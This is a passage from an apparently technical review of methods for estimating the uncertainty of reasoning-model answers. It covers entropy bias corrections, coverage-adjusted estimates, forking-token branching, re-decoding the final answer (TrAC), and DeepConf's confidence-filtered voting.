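Much of the loss comes from answers that don't appear in the sample. An answer with probability 0.05 is missing from all eight traces with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. On average, eight traces contain about three of the five answers, and about 14% of further traces would give one of the missing answers.

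This bias does not always matter. On four-option questions with eight traces each, the correction adds 3/16, or 0.19 nats, to every estimate, which leaves the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC unchanged. The correction is useful when one threshold is used for questions with different numbers of possible answers, or when estimates come from different numbers of traces. Uneven bias can distort comparisons. Arora and colleagues repeated a linguistic study that measured the association between nouns' grammatical gender and the adjectives around them as a difference between two entropies. Replacing the plug-in estimate with a better one nearly halved the measured association.

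### What eight unanimous traces cost and leave open

If all eight traces agree, the plug-in estimate of entropy is 0. Let $q$ be the chance that a new trace gives a different answer. The chance that all eight traces give the leading answer is $(1-q)^8$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is 0.31. At 95% confidence, eight matching answers therefore rule out only values of $q$ above 0.31. A model that departs from its usual answer in one trace out of ten will produce eight matching answers 43% of the time.

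More traces narrow this range, but the extra compute depends on their length. According to *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026), traces from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, run from 12,000 to 23,000 tokens. The table below shows the compute needed for one question at 20,000 tokens per trace. Its bias column uses the five-answer example.

| Traces | Tokens | First-order bias of the entropy (nats) | Largest chance of a different answer that unanimity leaves open (95% confidence) |
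|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 160,000 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 16 | 320,000 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 40 | 800,000 | 0.05 | 7% |
| 100 | 2,000,000 | 0.02 | 3% |

Both kinds of uncertainty fall roughly in proportion to $1/N$, so halving either one takes about twice as many traces. Getting the last column down to 1% takes 299 unanimous traces, or about 6 million tokens. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that agreement-based methods usually need 10 to 40 samples per question, which is 200,000 to 800,000 tokens at 20,000 tokens per trace.

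Researchers often limit the length of each trace to save compute, which also changes the entropy estimate. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used eight traces per question and at most 16,384 tokens per trace because of limited computing power, and discarded unfinished traces. That study was about shortening traces, but doing the same when estimating entropy would distort the result. If four of eight traces reach 12 and the other four run out of tokens, discarding the unfinished ones gives an entropy of 0, while counting "no answer" as an answer gives 0.69. Wrong answers tend to come with longer outputs, so discarding unfinished traces probably removes more wrong answers than right ones. Del and colleagues avoided most of this problem by allowing up to 60,000 tokens per trace, or up to 480,000 for eight traces. Sampling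 several continuations from one trace takes less compute, but it measures uncertainty given that trace.

### Estimating the answers that have not appeared

The Miller–Madow correction needs $M$, which is known for a multiple-choice question but not for an open one. Using the number of distinct answers in the sample in place of $M$ corrects only part of the bias. In the five-answer example, the sample contains about three distinct answers on average, so the correction averages 0.13 nats, about half of the bias.

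Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from a limited catch. They use the number of species caught exactly once, because many such species suggest that many more remain unseen. If $f_1$ answers appear exactly once among $N$ samples, the Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the share of the model's probability on answers already seen, is $1-f_1/N$.

McCabe and colleagues use this idea to estimate the semantic alphabet size, the number of distinct meanings a model can produce in reply to a question. Their inputs are the number of samples $N$, the number of distinct groups observed $k$, the number of groups with a single member $f_1$, and a score $U$ that reflects how similar the answers are to one another. $U$ comes from the estimated probabilities that each answer implies each other answer. It treats the answers as points in a network and adds up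 a quantity that comes to 1 for each clearly separate cluster, with fractions where clusters overlap. The estimate is

$$\hat S=\begin{cases}U & \text{if } f_1=N,\\[4pt] \max\!\left(\dfrac{kN}{N-f_1},\;U\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The first case is needed because the Good–Turing formula divides by zero when every answer differs. McCabe and colleagues then compute a coverage-adjusted entropy. With $c=k/\hat S$ and $\hat p_i$ the observed frequency of group $i$, it is

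$$\hat H_{\mathrm{hybrid}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{c\,\hat p_i\ln(c\,\hat p_i)}{1-(1-c\,\hat p_i)^N}.$$

Multiplying by $c$ shrinks each frequency to leave some probability for unseen answers. The denominator is the probability that an answer of that frequency appears at least once in $N$ samples. Dividing by it gives extra weight to the rare answers observed, to compensate for the unseen ones.

Suppose the five-answer model produces one answer five times, another twice and a third once. Then $k=3$, $f_1=1$ and $kN/(N-f_1)=24/7\approx3.4$. If two answers either match or don't, as with numbers, $U$ equals $k$, so the estimate is 3.4 and $c$ is 0.875.

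| Estimate from this sample | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|
| Plug-in | 0.90 |
| Miller–Madow, with the 3 observed answers | 1.03 |
| Miller–Madow, with all 5 possible answers | 1.15 |
| Coverage-adjusted (hybrid) | 1.12 |
| True value | 1.16 |

The corrections do well here because the sample is close to a typical one, but they could be far off on a less typical sample. They also do nothing in the case that matters most, when all eight traces agree. Then $k$ is 1 and $f_1$ is 0, so the estimated alphabet size is 1 and the adjusted entropy is still 0.

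### How the alphabet size estimator performed

McCabe and colleagues compared their estimate from ten samples with a reference entropy computed from 100 samples of the same model, weighting each answer by the probability the model gave it. Across five models and four sets of factual questions, the hybrid estimate had the smallest mean squared error in all 20 combinations. For Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the error from 0.68 to 0.45 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and from 1.68 to 0.80 on BioASQ, a biomedical set. An error of 0.45 is still large, since its square root, 0.67, is more than half the entropy of the five-answer example. The reference is also a plug-in estimate and therefore slightly too low. Weighting by the model's probabilities did not help, because it gave almost the same distribution, and the same underestimate, as plain counting.

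They then tested how well eleven scores separated right answers from wrong ones, and ranked the scores by how often each had the higher AUROC in head-to-head comparisons. The estimated number of distinct meanings ranked first to fourth (95% interval), $U$ alone first to third, and the coverage-adjusted entropy fourth or fifth. The raw count of distinct answers ranked seventh to eleventh, level with plug-in semantic entropy. The Good–Turing count was in the same low group, so the improvement seems to come from $U$, which captures partial similarity between sentences.

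The study did not include reasoning traces. Its models had between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters and no reasoning training, and their answers were single sentences of at most 100 tokens. The ranking may not carry over to reasoning models, because when final answers are numbers or option letters, $U$ equals the raw count and the part of the method that seems to have produced the gain has no effect. The Good–Turing part would still apply, but it did not improve error detection in these tests.

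*SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) computed semantic entropy from ten samples per question for seven reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT OSS 120B, on three multiple-choice benchmarks. Its average AUROC was 0.741, against 0.745 for asking the model once for its confidence, which took about a tenth of the compute. Semantic entropy did better, with 0.899 against 0.877, on a measure of how accurate the remaining answers are as a system declines more of the uncertain ones. The paper also proposes its own score, based on hedging words in the trace, which could have biased its comparisons, but that score is not one of the two compared here. Ties among questions with unanimous answers probably lower semantic entropy's AUROC, as they do for the vote fraction.

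### Errors that better estimation cannot remove

More traces bring the estimate closer to the model's true answer entropy. Del and colleagues found that the AUROC of agreement, a closely related score, rose on mathematics from 0.71 with two traces to 0.79 with eight. But neither the true entropy nor the true vote fraction indicates whether the most common answer is correct, so more traces can't reveal an error that the model repeats in nearly all of them.

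A few labelled questions can show why a system has zero entropy on wrong answers. If eight traces agree on a wrong answer but 100 traces give different answers, the sample was too small. If all 100 agree, the model's answer distribution is concentrated on the wrong answer, and the tokens are better used on a signal that does not depend on agreement.

A model's answer entropy can fall while it becomes less likely to be right. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong ones 30% each. After more reasoning, it gives the right answer 10% of the time and one of the wrong ones 90%. This lowers its entropy from 1.09 to 0.33 nats. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) proved that lower entropy does not by itself imply a more probable right answer. To measure how often the two go together, they sampled 16 continuations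 at points along each trace and correlated the plug-in entropy of the answers with $-\ln p$ of the right answer. A positive correlation means that the right answer becomes more probable as entropy falls.

Across sixteen open-weight models, the correlation was often weak or negative before instruction training and usually higher after it. For Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K, it rose from −0.32 to 0.76. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.80 on GSM8K, but −0.77 on algebra problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute such reversals to problems beyond a model's ability. The 600-token limit on each generation may also have contributed, because a reasoning model often needs more than that for a competition problem. The researchers counted every output without a readable answer as the same "null" answer, so if most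 continuations ran out of tokens, the entropy would have been low.

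## Branching from a trace and asking for the answer again

Voting over eight traces bases the uncertainty estimate on only their final answers, ignoring the thousands of tokens before each one. The methods in this section start from an existing trace. Some sample new continuations from points along it, which shows where the answer became settled. Another has the model write the answer again after the trace is finished, which takes much less compute.

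### Where the answer distribution changes

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, worked out the most thorough version of branching. They first generate one trace by always choosing the most probable token. At each position $t$, they list the tokens that the model could plausibly have written there, insert each in turn, and sample a batch of continuations to a final answer. If $s_t$ is the prefix before position $t$, this estimates

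$$o_t(a)=\sum_w p(w\mid x,s_t)\,p(a\mid x,s_t,w),$$

where $w$ ranges over the candidate tokens. The model supplies the first factor directly, and the continuations estimate the second.

Suppose the next token is "so" with probability 0.7 or "but" with probability 0.3, and the final answer is 12 in 90% of continuations after "so" and 20% after "but". Before this token, the share of continuations that end in 12 is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the trace continues with "so", the share rises to 0.90. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues call a token that sharply shifts the distribution of answers a forking token.

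They ran the analysis on GPT-3.5 over seven tasks and tested each trace statistically for abrupt changes. In one HotpotQA question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely answer until the 34th token, where the distribution suddenly concentrated on a wrong one, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were words with obvious consequences, such as a year, but others were punctuation marks or spaces.

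The analysis takes a lot of compute. Sampling 30 continuations of about 100 tokens at each position of a 200-token answer generates 600,000 tokens, even with only one candidate token per position. Sampling an 8,000-token reasoning trace as densely would generate nearly a billion.

### Pooling continuations between forks

In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) reduced this computation by relying on the fact that neighbouring positions usually have nearly the same answer distribution. They studied two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on the 100 multiple-choice questions in tinyMMLU. As a reference, they drew 200 continuations for each candidate token with a probability of at least 0.05, at every token for Llama and at every sentence for the reasoning model, whose traces are longer. Generating this reference took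 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per trace.

They first checked how much of the variation along a trace was real. On two questions with 1,000 continuations per position, the difference between separate subsets shrank with sample size $S$ as $S^{-0.49}$, almost exactly the $S^{-0.5}$ expected from sampling noise alone. With 20 continuations, an answer whose true share is 0.5 has a standard error of 0.11, so neighbouring positions can differ by 0.15 even when the true share is the same. Dense sampling removes these fluctuations and leaves long, nearly flat stretches with a few abrupt changes between them.

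The algorithm therefore starts by looking for change points. If it divides the trace into segments, with $n_j$ continuations in segment $j$ and $\hat H_j$ the plug-in entropy of their pooled answers, the standard multinomial version minimises

$$\sum_j n_j\hat H_j+\beta m,$$

where $m$ is the number of change points and $\beta$ is a penalty for each. Take ten positions with 20 continuations each. In the first five, the answers split evenly between A and B, and in the last five, 95% are B. Treated as one segment, the 200 answers cost 118. Split in the middle, they cost 69 + 20 = 89. The algorithm keeps the change point if $\beta$ is below the difference, about 28.

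Next, it pools the answer counts within each segment. If $n_u(a)$ is the number of continuations from position $u$ that end in $a$, the smoothed share at position $t$ is, apart from any prior counts,

$$\tilde o_t(a)=\frac{\sum_u e^{-(t-u)^2/2h^2}\,n_u(a)}{\sum_b\sum_u e^{-(t-u)^2/2h^2}\,n_u(b)},$$

where $u$ ranges only over positions in the same segment. Nearby positions count most, and the bandwidth $h$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. Cross-validation on the same data chooses $\beta$, $h$ and the cost function. With 20 continuations per position, the algorithm fits on 16, checks how well the result predicts the other four, and rotates.

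Bigelow, Zur and colleagues measured error as the total variation distance from the reference, or half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. For example, shares of 0.6 and 0.4 are 0.1 away from an even split. After they subtracted the noise in the reference, the average error of the smoothed estimate fell from 0.027 with five continuations per position to 0.006 with 100. The table gives the factor by which smoothing multiplied the effective number of continuations.

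| Continuations per position | Llama, every token | Llama, every fourth token | Reasoning model, every sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22.1 | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Five smoothed continuations at every token were about as accurate as 110 unsmoothed ones, but the gain came mostly from stretches where the distribution changes little. Smoothing also helped near forks that shifted the distribution by at least 0.10. The advantage disappeared at a threshold of 0.15, which 35 questions met, and at 0.20, which 21 questions met, smoothing was slightly worse than the raw counts. Skipping positions is also risky. With 30 continuations, the error near forks rose from 0.07 when sampling every fourth token to 0.16 when sampling every sixteenth, which effectively missed the fork.

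The evidence for reasoning models is thin. Continuations from the distilled model could run to at most 1,536 tokens, and in one displayed example the "fork" is the point where continuations stop reaching an answer, which may reflect the token limit more than a decision about the problem. The algorithm's 90% intervals contained the true value only 48% to 64% of the time, so only the point estimates are usable. The team developed the smoothing method on two questions from one model. An AI agent called Silico did the research and wrote the first draft under human direction.

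### When falling answer entropy means progress

The entropy of $o_t$ shows how settled the answer is at each position. It tends to fall as a trace proceeds, and some systems stop a trace early because of that fall. But a model can also settle on a wrong answer. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues state the condition under which a fall is good news and call it the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption. Let $H_k$ be the answer entropy after $k$ steps and $v_k$ the probability of a correct answer at that point. The assumption is

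$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\ln\frac{v_k}{v_{k-1}}\;\middle|\;H_k<H_{k-1}\right]\ge\varepsilon_k>0.$$

The assumption requires only that steps that lower the entropy raise the log-probability of a correct answer on average, so many of them can still be misleading. For example, if two such steps raise $v$ from 0.4 to 0.9 and a third lowers it from 0.4 to 0.1, the changes in $\log v$ are 0.81, 0.81 and −1.39, which average slightly above zero. The assumption would hold even though one of the three steps led towards a wrong answer.

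Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that training determines whether the assumption holds. A model trained to predict text learns how reasoning relates to the answers that follow it, right or wrong. Fine-tuning on correct solutions, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers, ties the reasoning to correctness. To test this, they fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter base version of Gemma 2 on worked solutions from GSM8K. The correlation between answer entropy and $-\ln v$ along each trace was negative at first and became positive during training.

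Without instruction training, the base 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 still had a correlation of 0.78 on GSM8K, higher than several instruction-tuned models. On the harder MATH problems its correlation dropped to 0.29, while the instruction-tuned version reached 0.73. Llama 3.1 8B, which had instruction training but no reasoning training, had a correlation of 0.49 on MATH, while the model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had −0.77. This makes the 600-token limit a more likely cause of the distilled model's negative correlation.

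Token order also matters. Shuffling the tokens within each prefix cut the distilled model's correlation on GSM8K from 0.80 to 0.02, so the trend does not come from length alone. Doubling the continuations from 16 to 32 per prefix, tested on a smaller set of questions, changed the correlations by up to about 0.09 but did not change the pattern. Sixteen continuations are still few for this purpose. If the correct answer has a probability of 5%, all 16 miss it about 44% of the time, and the logarithm of an observed share of zero is undefined.

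These correlations are indirect evidence for the assumption. Testing it directly would require estimating the gain at every step that lowers entropy, which Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues considered too computationally demanding. Falling answer entropy is a reasonable sign of progress on questions within a model's ability, but users can check whether questions are within its ability only by testing it on labelled questions of similar difficulty.

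### Uncertain wording, settled answer

Sampling continuations at every step takes so much compute that many methods instead use the entropy of the next token, which requires no extra sampling. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* gives an example of how badly the two measures can differ. The paper concerns reinforcement learning that branches a trace and compares the branches' outcomes, which requires finding the few positions where branching would be informative.

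*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives the example of a trace that OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, an open reasoning model, wrote for an AIME 2025 problem. At each of 128 line breaks, the researchers sampled 16 continuations and recorded the share that ended correctly. From some point on, all 16 were correct at every break. A selector that chose the ten breaks with the highest next-token entropy still put six of them in this stretch, where the model was unsure which words to write next even though the outcome was settled.

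The alternative selector interrupts the trace at each line break with a short phrase asking for the final answer and reads the model's probabilities for the first token of the reply. If $p$ and $q$ are these distributions at two consecutive breaks and $m=(p+q)/2$, it scores the stretch between them by the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\tfrac12\sum_v q(v)\ln\frac{q(v)}{m(v)},$$

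which is 0 when the two are the same and at most $\ln 2$. The ten breaks with the highest divergence captured changes in the success rate that added up to 1.56, against 0.44 for the entropy selector.

The size of that gap is less certain than the six wasted forks. The paper defines a turning point as a change of at least 0.25 between consecutive breaks, or four of the 16 continuations. When the true success rate stays at 0.5, two samples of 16 differ by at least that much about a fifth of the time, so some of the measured change is probably the kind of noise that *Forking Fast* smooths away. In the settled stretch, by contrast, all the continuations agreed at every break.

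The broader comparison covered four models on AIME and GPQA Diamond. A selector based on shifts in the predicted answer ranked first in all eight combinations, and next-token entropy did about as well as choosing line breaks blindly. The margins were sometimes narrow, as on GPQA, where the best selector's average error in reconstructing the success curve was 5.94, against 6.04 for the best alternative. Token entropy may still be useful for predicting whether a trace will end correctly, which is what Grünefeld and colleagues used it for, because that is a different task from finding the step that decides the outcome.

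### Voting over continuations from one fork

*Fork-Think with Confidence* (Al-Khalili, Hakim and colleagues, 2026) uses branching to reduce the compute needed for voting. The model writes the first 2,048 tokens of a trace, always choosing the most probable token. The method then finds the position where the model was least confident, samples 32 continuations from there, and takes the most common answer.

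The paper's printed confidence formula appears to have the wrong sign. It averages the log-probabilities of the ten most likely tokens and selects the position with the lowest average. Ten equally likely tokens average −2.3, while one token with probability 0.99 and nine sharing the rest equally average −6.1, so the formula selects the position where the model is most certain. Negating the average would match the method's description.

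On AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B used 14.2 million tokens and reached 81.8% accuracy with forking, compared with 20.2 million tokens and 80.1% with 32 independent traces. With 30 questions, that accuracy difference is about half a question. On GPQA Diamond, forking reduced a distilled DeepSeek model's token use by 25%, but its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.1%. Phi-4-reasoning-plus used only 3% to 8% fewer tokens. Sharing a prefix explains only part of Qwen3-8B's saving, which was the largest. For 32 traces, it can save at most 31 × 2,048 tokens per question, about 9% of what Qwen3-8B used with independent traces, so the continuations must also have been shorter than independent traces.

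Agreement among the 32 continuations estimates $p(a\mid x,s)$, the answer distribution given their shared prefix. If the first 2,048 tokens misread the question, all 32 continuations start from that mistake, and the vote fraction will look more reassuring than one from independent traces.

### Decoding the answer again

Yu and colleagues' method, TrAC, reuses the finished trace without sampling new reasoning. It closes the thinking, appends the fixed cue "The final answer is", and lets the model write at most 16 more tokens, always choosing the most probable one. It then checks whether this second answer matches the first.

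Yu and colleagues illustrate it with the equation 3(x − 2) = 24. In the trace, the model divides by 3 to get x − 2 = 8, adds 2 to get x = 10, and then answers 8, an intermediate value. The model may assign 8 a high probability because it appears in the trace. Decoding again from the same trace would give 10, and the mismatch would flag the error.

Across five mathematics benchmarks and six reasoning models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, the two answers matched on 87.6% of correct traces and 24.7% of incorrect ones. For a model that is right 60% of the time, a match would raise the probability of a correct answer to 84%, and a mismatch would lower it to 20%.

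Those rates vary considerably by dataset, and a match is much weaker evidence of a correct answer on Minerva than the overall rates suggest. In a separate test on Minerva, a set of technical quantitative questions, Qwen3-8B was right on 31% of questions, but its two answers matched on 67%. Even if they matched on every correct trace, they must also have matched on at least 53% of the incorrect ones.

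Most incorrect traces gave a different second answer, which is also surprising because a model is usually almost certain of its answer once the trace is complete. One possible reason is that many traces were unfinished. Qwen3-8B solved 79% of MATH500 in these tests, whereas Althoubi, who allowed up to 32,768 tokens, measured about 95% for reasoning models including this one. If a token limit cut off many traces, the second decoding would often give an answer where the first had none, and the signal would partly detect truncation, which can be checked directly.

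Besides the match, TrAC records four numbers from the second answer's tokens: the average log-probability, the lowest, the average over the first two tokens, and the value for the first token. A logistic regression, trained on traces labelled correct or incorrect, combines these five features with 27 others that summarise token probabilities along the original trace.

### Comparison with eight votes

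The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the six models. The vote score is the most common answer's vote fraction.

| Benchmark | Vote over eight traces | Second answer alone | TrAC | TrAC with eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.849 | 0.741 | 0.896 | 0.902 |
| MATH500 | 0.937 | 0.901 | 0.931 | 0.962 |
| Minerva | 0.764 | 0.695 | 0.760 | 0.794 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.914 | 0.905 | 0.940 | 0.954 |
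| AIME | 0.925 | 0.926 | 0.944 | 0.965 |
| Average | 0.878 | 0.834 | 0.894 | 0.916 |

TrAC beat voting by only 0.016 (95% interval 0.010 to 0.022), but it needed one full trace instead of eight. On Qwen3-8B, it added 2% to the time for a single trace, while eight parallel traces took 2.4 times as long and used about eight times the tokens. The second answer and its probabilities did not beat voting by themselves, so TrAC's lead depends on adding the token summary, which alone reached 0.789.

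TrAC was also trained on correctness labels, which the plain vote did not use. To control for this, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the vote fraction, the answer entropy and the token features, without the second answer. It reached 0.871, no better than the plain vote, so labels alone do not explain the gain. In another control, they gave the model a different trace before asking for the answer. The AUROC of the second-answer features fell from 0.834 to 0.681, so the signal depends on the content of the trace.

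Asking for the answer again is most useful for errors that every sample repeats. All eight traces agreed in 7,485 cases, and 243 of those answers were wrong. The vote fraction is the same in all these cases, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones, but the second-answer features did so with an AUROC of 0.839. These features can help only when a trace weakly supports its answer, so they would still miss a wrong answer that its trace strongly supports.

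The results outside mathematics were worse. On GPQA Diamond and a date-reasoning task, the second-answer features averaged 0.685 against 0.791 for voting, and voting did better in all five comparisons. A classifier trained on mathematics also transferred poorly to other subjects. Within mathematics, a classifier trained on four of the benchmarks worked about as well on the fifth as one trained on the fifth, so a user may not need labels for every new set of math problems. Results were mixed when the classifier was tested on a model it had not been trained on.

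TrAC needs token probabilities and the ability to continue from a raw trace, so it can't be used with most closed reasoning models. Yu and colleagues also tried to set a threshold on TrAC's score that would guarantee a maximum error rate. The guarantee held on data like the training data but failed when the subject changed, and more cautious versions rejected nearly every answer.

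## Token probabilities as a score for the whole trace

Saving a trace's token probabilities takes almost no compute. TrAC uses a summary of them alongside its second answer, but other methods use them alone. These methods differ mainly in how they reduce thousands of values to one score.

### Sums and averages

Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to the $t$-th token of a trace with $T$ tokens. The log-probability of the whole trace is

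$$\ln p(r\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t.$$

This total falls as the trace grows, even if the model is equally confident in every token. Summed entropy rises with length instead, because the entropy of each next-token distribution is never negative.

Dividing by $T$ gives the mean log-probability and the mean entropy, which don't grow just because the trace is longer. Braun and colleagues average entropy over the trace for this reason and combine the result with a signal from the model's hidden states.

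The entropy of only the final answer's tokens is a less reliable score. Althoubi found that for Olmo-3-Think-32B, an open reasoning model, it had an AUROC of 0.39 on MATH-500 and 0.80 on AIME. Across eight models, its AUROC averaged over five benchmarks ranged from 0.45 to 0.62, while that of the entropy of eight sampled answers ranged from 0.83 to 0.88.

### DeepConf's token confidence

The best-known score for whole traces comes from Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, whose method is called DeepConf. At each position $i$, it takes the $k$ most probable next tokens, with probabilities $P_i(1),\dots,P_i(k)$, and computes the token confidence

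$$C_i=-\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j).$$

A high value means that the model is sure of the next token. This looks backwards, because a negative log-probability usually measures surprise. It works because most of the $k$ tokens are ones the model did not favor. When one token takes nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and large negative logarithms. With $k=4$:

| Next-token distribution | Token confidence |
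|---|---|
| Peaked: 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 3.46 |
| Flat over four tokens: 0.25 each | 1.39 |
| Flat over 100 tokens: 0.01 each | 4.61 |

The last row shows a weakness of the formula. If the probability spreads far beyond the top $k$ tokens, all $k$ of them become unlikely and the score rises again, even though the model is very uncertain about the next token. Later studies of DeepConf use $k=20$, and a model mid-calculation probably rarely spreads its probability widely enough for this to matter.

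The average of $C_i$ over a trace is close to Self-Certainty, an earlier score that measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform. Fu and colleagues argue that such an average hides short drops in confidence. If confidence drops by 4 for 100 tokens in a trace of 8,000, the average falls by only 0.05.

DeepConf therefore averages token confidence over a sliding window of the last 2,048 tokens to get a "group confidence" at each position. The same drop lowers the group confidence by 0.20. The lowest group confidence is the minimum over all windows in the trace, and a softer version averages the lowest tenth of the windows. Tail confidence is the average over the last 2,048 tokens of the trace, on the reasoning that the conclusion matters most. Confidence at the start of a trace was of little use. When Fu and colleagues kept only the traces with the highest confidence in their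 first 10% of tokens, average accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.9%.

### Weighted votes and filtered votes

A trace-level score can change a vote in two ways. A weighted vote adds up the confidence of the traces behind each answer,

$$V(a)=\sum_{t} C_t\,\mathbb{1}[a_t=a],$$

where $C_t$ is now the score of trace $t$ and $a_t$ its final answer. Filtering first discards all but the most confident traces, and the weighted vote then takes place among those that remain.

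Weighting the traces rarely changes which answer wins. If 300 traces give one answer and 212 another, the second answer wins only if its traces' weights are at least 1.42 times as large on average. Filtering is much more drastic, because it gives most traces a weight of zero.

Fu and colleagues generated 4,096 traces per question from each of five open reasoning models, on four mathematics competitions and, for three of the models, GPQA Diamond. They then drew 512 traces at a time and repeated each test 64 times. The table gives the change in accuracy from using tail confidence instead of a plain vote over 512 traces, averaged over benchmarks. DeepSeek-8B is Qwen3-8B trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces.

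| Model | Weighting all traces (points) | Keeping the top 10% (points) | Range across benchmarks, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | +0.2 | +5.5 | +0.1 to +14.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +1.2 | −6.9 to +6.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.2 | +0.4 | −2.1 to +4.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.2 | −1.0 | −2.7 to +0.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.5 | +0.6 | −4.0 to +2.9 |

Filtering helped on average, but DeepSeek-8B accounts for about four-fifths of the total gain. The other four models gained an average of about 0.4 points. In the paper's headline result, GPT-OSS-120B reached 99.9% on AIME 2025, against 97.0% for a plain vote. The competition has only 30 questions, so the difference is less than one question, and the same setting lowered the same model's accuracy by 4.0 points on HMMT, another mathematics competition. The 64 repetitions reuse the same traces for the same questions, so they can't show whether a gain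 would carry over to new questions.

Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to cases where the most confident traces agree on a wrong answer. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's best accuracy with a plain vote was 82.6%. When they filtered by lowest group confidence, accuracy fell to 79.5% with half the traces kept and 77.9% with a tenth kept. They recommend keeping 90% as the safer choice, but its average accuracy with tail confidence was 83.3%, close to the plain vote's 83.0%.

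Filtering finished traces also saves no compute. For DeepSeek-8B on AIME 2024, 512 traces used about 12 million tokens per question, and the strict filter then discarded nine-tenths of the traces. DeepConf's online version stops weak traces while the model is still generating them.

### Two studies of weighted voting

Althoubi compared weighted voting with the plain vote in 280 tests, covering seven weighting methods, eight model configurations and five benchmarks, with eight traces per question. Six of the methods used one signal each, such as token entropy, answer log-probability or trace length, and the seventh used a fitted combination of all six. Because some of so many tests would appear to succeed by chance, the study applied the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold as the number of tests grows. No test showed a significant improvement after the correction. Even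 without it, only five comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 expected by chance.

The lack of significant results is weak evidence that weighting makes no difference. The weighted and plain votes differed in only 1,010 of 65,576 cases, an average of three to four questions per comparison. With four such questions, an exact test can't reach a p-value of 0.05 even if the weighted vote wins all of them. Althoubi acknowledges that the tests are conservative for this reason and relies more on the decisions themselves. Where the two votes differed, the weighted one was right 56.3% of the time, a net gain of about 0.2 percentage points over all cases.

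Fu and colleagues found something similar. Across their 23 combinations of model and benchmark, weighting by any DeepConf score without filtering gave an average accuracy between 83.0% and 83.2%, against 83.0% for the plain vote. In both studies, weighting made almost no difference. Althoubi did not test filtering, so the studies can't conflict on that point. With eight traces, keeping the top 10% would leave a single trace and no vote to take.

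Two other studies filtered smaller sets of traces, both using a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, drew 128 traces per question. Keeping the top 10% by tail confidence lowered accuracy from 93.3% to 92.3% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 93.7% on MATH and from 81.7% to 74.7% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They suggest that the remaining traces, about 13 per question, were too few. The model's size and type could also be responsible, and a vote over 13 randomly chosen traces would help separate the two explanations. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, filtered sets of 16 traces and found no score that consistently beat the full vote.

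The evidence for filtering therefore comes mainly from one model with hundreds of traces per question. Anyone who already has that many traces can test a filter on labelled questions before using it.

### Whether answer probability changes its meaning

Althoubi also reports that the relationship between an answer's log-probability and its correctness can reverse when thinking is switched on. In a linear model that predicts correctness from six signals at once, the weight on answer log-probability for Qwen3-8B was +0.129 with thinking off and −0.176 with thinking on, so a more probable answer counted against correctness when the model was thinking. The weight was also negative for the other three reasoning models. But for Qwen3-32B it was negative in both modes, at −0.080 without thinking and −0.379 with it, so Althoubi claims a reversal only for the 8B model.

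A negative weight in such a model describes what the signal adds once the other five are known, including agreement among the samples, so the signal alone could still rank right answers above wrong ones. If agreement already accounts for most of the confidence in correct answers, the leftover part of the log-probability may mark overconfident answers. Each weight also comes from a single fit without an interval, and the reversed term is minor compared with agreement, which had a weight of 1.02 in the same model. The reversal is still a good reason to check a signal's direction for each model and mode before using it.

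The fitted combination gained little over agreement alone. On the four benchmarks that Althoubi did not use for fitting, its AUROC was 0.0003 lower on average.

### Uncertainty as a curve

An average discards the order of the tokens, and the minimum keeps only one window. Grünefeld and colleagues instead summarise how uncertainty develops along the trace, which they call an uncertainty trace profile. At each token they compute three measures:

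- the entropy of the next-token distribution;
- $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token, which is largest when $p$ is 0.5;
- the squared length of the gradient of $p$ with respect to the model's parameters, which estimates how much $p$ would change if training had produced slightly different parameters.

Computing each of the three measures for both the next token and the eventual answer gives six curves. Five numbers describe each curve: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope of a straight line fitted to it, and how closely it follows that line. A classifier trained on correctness labels takes all 30 numbers as input.

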